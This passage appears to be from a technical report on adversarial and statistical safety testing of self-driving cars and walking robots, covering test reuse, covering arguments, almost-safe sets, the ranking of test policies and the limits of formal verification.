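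For driving, testers have the more specific knowledge that Wolpert asks for. Physics implies that a car has less time to react when the gap is short and the closing speed is high, and crash records are consistent with this. Testers who want to find a failure therefore have good reason to test such situations early. They have much less knowledge to guide them when the suspected fault lies in how a neural network responds to an unusual combination of measurements.

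### Reusing tests on another system

Despite these objections, an order tuned to one system may still not suit the next. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) reached this conclusion in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, using counterexamples rather than an impossibility theorem. They showed that the quality of a test depends on the system, and that a reused test can miss faulty behaviour. They criticised the common practices of recording scenarios during test drives and compiling catalogues of standard tests.

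A good test for one system can lose its value for another. Suppose a recorded cut-in leaves one car barely enough room to brake. A second car that normally keeps a longer gap will be farther back when the other vehicle moves over, so the same cut-in is harmless to it. The second car may have a fault that this scenario never triggers, such as braking too late for a stopped vehicle, in which case it passes because the test was poorly chosen.

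Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing recorded drives to test a new system is generally equivalent to testing at random. A recording may happen to be a good test for the new system or may be irrelevant to it, and the tester can't tell which without more information. They conclude that each new system needs new test cases.

The claim of equivalence to random testing is too strong when systems share weaknesses. The traffic that Feng and colleagues trained against one simulated driver also sped up the testing of another, and failures from earlier in training exposed faults in most, but not all, of Uesato and colleagues' fully trained humanoids. Reusing tests can therefore save a great deal of work, but passing old tests is poor evidence that a new system is safe.

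According to Weng and colleagues, manufacturers have traditionally built test catalogues by studying police reports and recorded crashes, identifying dangerous situations, and turning those into standard tests. This has worked for decades with simple functions such as lane keeping and automatic braking, where most cars respond in similar ways. It is less reliable for a fully self-driving car, whose failures may not match those of human drivers.

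Pretschner and colleagues propose keeping the general types of scenario and replacing the specific tests. A type, such as "another vehicle cuts in", draws on what testers already know about traffic but leaves the speeds, distances and timing open. For each new system, a search program runs simulations to find the values most dangerous for that system. Weng and colleagues count each new version of a robot's software as a different system, so by their definition the search would have to start again with every update.

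## Can adversarial testing support a worst-case guarantee?

Adversarial testing can support a worst-case guarantee only if the tester adds assumptions about scenarios that nobody has run. A tester might want to make any of these claims:

- The system can fail. One confirmed failure proves this, however the tester found it.
- The system fails in fewer than a fraction ε of runs, with a stated confidence. Enough clean random runs prove this by the zero-failure formula, but only for the distribution that the scenarios came from.
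- The system never fails in any allowed scenario. This is the worst-case guarantee, and clean runs alone cannot prove it.

A long clean record is poor evidence that a failure rate is exactly zero. Suppose a tester thinks a car is equally likely to have no faults or to have a fault that causes, on average, one crash in 100 million runs. A million clean runs would raise the probability that it has no faults only from 50% to 50.25%, because a faulty car would almost certainly complete them without crashing too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which studies autonomous vehicles, makes the similar point that even an extensive historical record can't distinguish systems without design faults from systems whose faults very rarely cause a failure.

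An unsuccessful search has the same weakness, because it may simply have missed the failures, as one adversary did with the ANYmal robot.

### The covering argument

A tester can prove that a system never fails if nearby scenarios always have similar outcomes. Suppose a scenario is defined by variables such as speeds and distances, and its robustness score, which is above zero when the system is safe, changes by at most L for each unit of change in the scenario. The tester divides the space of scenarios into cells that extend at most a distance δ from their centres, and runs the scenario at each centre. If a centre scores more than Lδ, every scenario in its cell scores above zero. If all the centres score more than Lδ, the system is safe in every scenario in the space.

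For example, suppose the score is the smallest gap between two cars, and changing the starting speed by up to 1 m/s changes that gap by at most three metres. If the smallest gap in a run is four metres, the cars can't collide at any starting speed within 1 m/s of the one tested. A gap of two metres doesn't rule out a collision across that range, so the tester has to divide that cell further.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, give the number of cells as

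N ≥ |Φ|/(2δ)ⁿ,

where |Φ| is the volume of the space. With ten cells per variable, four variables take 10⁴ tests and 20 variables take 10²⁰. A driver who makes one choice every half second for ten seconds already adds 20 variables. At a million runs per second, 10²⁰ tests would take about three million years. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the number of tests by 16 for four variables and by about a million for 20.

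Weng and colleagues show that if a system can move only a limited distance in one step, a tester can check that it never leaves a safe set by testing only states near the set's edge, because the system must pass through one of them before leaving. With 10 cells along each dimension, an outer layer one cell thick contains 5,904 of the 10,000 cells in four dimensions, so the tester can skip about 41% of them. In 20 dimensions, the layer contains almost 99% of the cells, so the tester can skip only about 1%.

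The calculation also assumes that each scenario always has the same outcome. Weng and colleagues note that if outcomes vary by chance, one visit to each cell is not enough. To show with 95% overall confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1% at any of the 10,000 centres, a tester needs about 1,215 runs without a failure at each, or about 12 million in total. Even then, the tester has shown only that failures are rare at the centres.

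The main difficulty is that testing cannot confirm the assumption. Two runs with very different scores show that L is large, but no number of runs shows that L is small, because an abrupt change could lie between any two tested scenarios. Such changes do occur in walking robots. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulated robot that withstood repeated pushes in at least 100 trials while stepping in place and at least 100 while walking at 0.4 m/s, but fell in two of five trials under the same pushes at 0.2 m/s. A tester using a grid with centres at 0 and 0.4 m/s would have declared 0.2 m/s safe, because the grid covers it.

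### Predicting the untested scenarios

A tester can reduce the number of runs with Bayesian optimisation. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score m(x) for every untested scenario x and a measure of uncertainty s(x). At each step, their program runs the scenario with the lowest pessimistic prediction,

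m(x) − b s(x),

where b is a number that sets the level of caution. If even the lowest one rises above zero, the program declares the system safe in every scenario.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this declaration is correct with a chosen probability if the true score is smooth enough. The required caution b includes a limit on how irregular the score can be, which the tester has to supply. Like L in the covering argument, this limit is an assumption about the system that clean runs can't confirm.

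A small example in their paper shows what happens when a model's smoothness assumption is wrong. The score is the larger of two smooth curves, so it has sharp corners, and it falls below zero in only about 1.6% of the range. When the program modelled each curve separately, it found the lowest point in all 15 repeats, taking about five steps. When it modelled the combined score as a single smooth curve, it failed to find the lowest point in five of the 15 repeats. In one illustrated case, the true score lay outside the model's 95% confidence band, and the search settled on a safe scenario.

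In another test, a simulated car had to stop before an obstacle despite errors in 100 successive sensor readings. The program found failures to stop in time within 250 runs. Testing every cell of a grid with ten cells per reading would take 10¹⁰⁰ runs, so a search over many variables can find a failure easily even when it is infeasible to prove that none exists.

### What clean adversarial runs prove

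Clean adversarial runs can still prove that failures are rare in ordinary use. If f(x) is the probability that scenario x ends in failure, the failure rate under the proposal distribution is ε_q = Σ q(x)f(x), and the nominal rate is

ε_p = Σ p(x)f(x) = Σ [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)f(x) ≤ W ε_q.

Here W is the largest value of p/q among all scenarios that could fail. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.001 on ε_q. Multiplying this bound by W gives the bound for ordinary use.

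| Where failures could lie | W | 95% bound on the nominal failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only where q samples at least 100 times as often as p | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Anywhere q samples at least as often as p | 1 | 0.001 |
| Also where q samples a tenth as often as p | 10 | 0.01 |
| Also where q never samples | no limit | none |

In the best case, every failure lies where the adversarial distribution q samples at least 100 times as often as the ordinary distribution p, and 3,000 adversarial runs support as strong a guarantee as 300,000 ordinary ones. But if failures could also lie where q samples a tenth as often as p, the same runs support no stronger a guarantee than 300 ordinary ones.

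The safeguard of drawing a tenth of the scenarios from p keeps W at or below 10, so 3,000 clean runs always support a bound of 0.01. This is no gain, because the roughly 300 ordinary runs among them would support the same bound alone. Similarly, if NADE lets its chosen vehicle drive normally half the time, each ordinary choice at a critical moment multiplies W by about 2. With up to two such moments in a run, W could reach 4. Unless the tester can rule out crashes after those ordinary choices, 3,000 clean NADE runs prove only a bound of 0.004.

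A tester estimating the failure rate can leave a group of scenarios untested if it is rare enough in ordinary use. A group that makes up one in a million ordinary runs can add at most one in a million to that rate, even if the system fails in all of them.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive the same kind of bound for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They sort the events such a system must handle into classes. In their example, the system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. If real events occur in the same proportions as the tests, the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of events instead of the assumed 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.04.

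They propose adding tests where the proportions are uncertain. Another 300 clean tests of the rarest class lower the bound to about 0.0022. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original bound of 0.001 holds as long as no class is more than ten percentage points more common than assumed. For self-driving cars, this suggests devoting some of the tests to situations that an adversarial search rarely samples, especially those whose frequency is poorly known.

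All of these bounds require random tests from a known distribution, because the formula needs a known q. They therefore don't apply when an optimiser picks each scenario by a fixed rule or a language model suggests scenarios with unknown probabilities. Runs without failures from these methods may make a tester more confident, but they can't be converted into a failure rate.

### Almost-safe sets

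Another approach is to ask where a system is safe as well as how often it fails. An almost-safe set, Φ, is a set of states that contains no failures and satisfies

P(a run that starts in Φ leaves Φ) ≤ ε.

The definition counts any exit from the set Φ as a violation, even if the robot doesn't crash, because the tester has not checked what happens outside Φ. A robot that never left Φ would stay safe indefinitely.

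To check a proposed set, the tester draws starting states from it at random and runs the system under a chosen test policy, such as a rule for how another car drives. The zero-failure formula gives the number of runs that must all stay inside the set for it to pass with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.0001, that number is 9,206.

The number is the same for four variables and for 20, because the claim allows some failures. If a set contains 10²⁰ equally likely cells, the system can fail every time from 10¹⁷ of them and still satisfy ε = 0.001. The chance of leaving the set can also accumulate over time. With ε = 0.001 and ten-second runs, a robot could have a 30% chance of leaving the set within an hour, even if it began every run from a fresh random state in the set.

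Usually the tester doesn't know the safe set in advance. Weng and colleagues find it by repeated trimming:

1. Divide all the states of interest into cells.
2. Start a run from the centre of a random cell.
3. If the run fails, remove the states it passed through and any states that earlier runs connected to them. Test nearby states next.
4. If the run passes safely through new states, add them to the set.
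5. Restart the count of clean runs whenever the set changes, and stop when the count reaches the number in the formula.

Weng and colleagues applied this to several walking controllers in simulation. For one controller of the humanoid Digit, the procedure took an average of 619 runs, including 342 for the final check with ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001. Controllers for Digit and the two-legged Cassie had almost-safe sets of similar size, but one handled sudden acceleration well and the other sudden braking, a difference that a single failure rate would not show.

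Weng and colleagues also tested robots with speed commands that alternated between fast and slow. A learned controller for Cassie coped with slow switching by following the commands and with fast switching by barely responding, but it fell at frequencies in between. They report that Digit's commercial controller had a similar problem when an operator moved the joystick back and forth, and that a firmware update seems to have fixed it.

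The stated confidence is too high for a set found by trimming, because the formula applies to one set chosen in advance. Each unsuitable candidate has a chance of up to β of passing by luck. If the procedure tests 100 candidates with β = 0.001, the chance of accepting an unsuitable one could be up to 10%. Lowering β to 0.00001 would reduce that maximum to 0.1% and lengthen the final check only from 342 runs to 570.

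Runs start only from the centre of each cell, which adds another assumption, that the centre represents the whole cell. In one driving experiment, each centre represented all states within five metres of its gap and within 5 m/s of each car's speed. A centre with a gap of ten metres therefore also represented a gap of five metres with a much higher closing speed.

### How the set depends on the test policy

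An almost-safe set describes safety under one test policy. A car that is safe behind a driver who brakes steadily may be unsafe behind one who cuts in.

*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) proves that two policies eventually lead to the same set if they can take the same dangerous actions in every state that matters. How often each policy takes those actions affects the number of runs needed but not the final set. This is an advantage over raw failure rates, which change when a policy takes dangerous actions more often.

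They tested this on a simulated pair of small wheeled robots described by six variables. One policy moved the second robot normally, and the other made it pursue the first robot by predicting its path. At ε = 0.001, the two policies gave sets of about the same size. At larger ε, the pursuing policy excluded more unsafe states.

Using the pursuing policy, the method classified 1.078% of the non-collision states as unsafe after an average of 5,250 runs. Monte Carlo testing gave a collision rate of 1.089% after 50,000 runs. The agreement is encouraging, but a match this close is partly luck, because the Monte Carlo rate has a standard error of about 4% of its value. A grid at the final resolution has about 250,000 cells, and the 5,250 runs can have started from at most about 2% of them. The result therefore estimates the size of the safe region, and the worst case could lie in an untested cell.

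### Five ways to drive the car in front

The condition for reaching the same set often fails because test policies differ in which actions they take, as well as how often they take them. Weng and colleagues tested two simulated cars behind a lead vehicle on a straight three-lane road. One car could only brake to avoid a collision, and the other could also change lanes. They used five policies to control the lead vehicle, one at a time. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs from random starting states that ended in a collision.

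| Lead vehicle's policy | Car that only brakes | Car that can change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its lane and speed | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Brake to a stop | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Cut in from the next lane, then brake to a stop (hybrid) | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Predict the car's path and keep getting in the way | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Neural network trained to cause collisions | 41.0% | 40.7% |

The neural network caused the most collisions, but it missed some that the simpler hybrid policy caused. In one case, the lead vehicle started ten metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s while the tested car travelled at 5 m/s. Under the hybrid policy, the lead vehicle stayed in its lane for a while, then cut in and braked at the right moment to cause a collision. When the neural network controlled it, the lead vehicle cut in too early and too abruptly, and the tested car stopped in time.

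The almost-safe sets for the car that could change lanes show more such cases. About 7% of all starting states were safe against the neural network but not against the hybrid policy, and about 32% were safe against the hybrid policy but not against the neural network. Some of the difference may come from chance and the coarse cells, but the collision above shows directly that the policy with the highest failure rate does not find every failure, so a regulator who used only the neural network would have approved the car in situations where a simpler test makes it crash.

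### Defining an aggressive test

Weng and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of aggressiveness. Policy 1 is more aggressive than policy 2 if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂,

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the almost-safe sets for the same system under each policy. Every state that is safe against the more aggressive policy is then also safe against the other, apart from the small fraction ε. A test with the more aggressive policy makes a test with the other unnecessary.

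By this definition, braking to a stop is more aggressive than keeping a steady speed, and the hybrid policy is more aggressive than braking to a stop. The hybrid policy, the path-predicting policy and the neural network can't be ranked, because each exposes failures that the others miss. To protect against all three, a tester should use all three and keep only the states that are safe against every one. Those states may still be unsafe against a policy outside these five.

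Comparing two policies directly means computing both sets in full, which takes many runs. To shorten this, Weng and colleagues compute only Φ₁, the set for policy 1, and then run policy 2 from random states inside it. If every run stays inside, policy 1 is at least as aggressive as policy 2. If a run crashes, that claim fails. If runs leave Φ₁ without crashing, the claim still holds as long as the states they reach outside it are rare enough. Otherwise, the tester has to compute the second set too.

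The saving was measured by comparing two sets of pushes against Cassie. The counts exclude the runs needed to find Φ₁, which both methods require.

| ε | Runs with the shortcut | Runs to work out the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88 | 271 |
| 0.01 | 917 | 3,061 |
| 0.001 | 9,206 | 18,482 |

The five driving policies gave 20 comparisons, counting each pair in both directions. Ten ended successfully after 917 runs, six ended with a collision, and four needed the full procedure, which took an average of 2,398 runs.

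The shortcut's rule about crashes is too strict for sets that are only almost safe. With ε = 0.01, one run in 1,000 from Φ₁ might still crash under policy 1. Another 917 runs of the same policy would then have a 60% chance of including a crash, in which case the shortcut would classify the policy as not as aggressive as itself. Allowing a few crashes would fix this but require more runs.

### What formal verification can prove

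Formal verification can prove that no failure exists because it uses a mathematical model of the system to cover all allowed scenarios at once. The proof applies to the real machine only if the model also applies to that machine.

Reachability analysis is one such method. It can work backwards from failure to find every state from which some disturbance could cause one. Let m(s) be the distance of state s from failure, and let s′ be the next state after disturbance d. The program repeatedly calculates

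V(s) = min [m(s), min over d of V(s′)],

starting with V = m. After k rounds, V(s) is the smallest distance from failure that the worst disturbances could produce within k steps. If the values stop changing, every state with V above zero is safe for good. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the continuous-time version of this idea to controllers that don't know their exact state.

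The standard calculation stores V on a grid, so it scales as poorly with dimension as the covering argument. With 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value, four variables take 0.8 gigabytes, five take 80 gigabytes and six take eight terabytes. A full grid is practical only up to about five variables. Digit has 30 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a velocity, which makes 60 variables before the tester adds any disturbances. Researchers can replace the grid with a neural network that approximates V, but then they have to verify the approximation.

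Other tools verify neural networks directly. Many of them take a range of possible inputs and calculate a range that must contain every possible output. For example, if one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 0.5, their difference must lie between 0.5 and 2. If that whole range is safe, so is every input. If part of it is unsafe, the tool can divide the inputs into smaller ranges and try again. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes several other approaches, including logical solvers and constrained optimisation. Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports the 2025 results.

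Checking one output of a network is much easier than checking a robot that uses the network repeatedly. The range computed after each step becomes the input to the next, so any unnecessary width carries over. If each step makes the range 10% wider than it needs to be and the excess compounds, the range is nearly 14,000 times too wide after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The size of the system that a tool can verify therefore depends on the length of the run, the range of starting states and the size of the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of these verifiers for control systems.

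Theorem provers don't need the grid because they reason about equations symbolically, so one proof can cover a whole range of speeds and distances. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies such a prover to a car controlled by a neural network. The engineer still has to write down the equations of motion, which a black-box tester usually doesn't have.

In a study of legged robots, Weng and colleagues argue that verification faces a dilemma. If an accurate model exists, engineers can use it to design a safe robot and don't need separate tests. If none exists, a proof about an inaccurate model doesn't certify the robot. This is too pessimistic, because a proof can allow for a limited error in the model, and tests can check whether the error stays within that limit. But testers then face the original problem of showing that the limit holds in scenarios they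 haven't run.

The pair of wheeled robots shows how a proof can fail in practice. Their collision-avoidance rule is mathematically guaranteed to keep them within a certain safe set. The guarantee assumes that the controller acts continuously, but the simulated controller acted only every tenth of a second. The theory also left out the program that chose where the robots should go. Weng and colleagues found that the robots needed more space than the theory predicted when they were heading towards each other.

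Proofs about part of a system can still make test results more useful. Suppose engineers prove that a simple emergency brake prevents every collision when another car cuts in more than 40 metres ahead, and that the main driving software can't override it. Any remaining cut-in failures must then occur at shorter distances, so an adversarial tester can concentrate the runs there. If every shorter cut-in is at least 100 times as likely under q as under p, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of one failure in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins.
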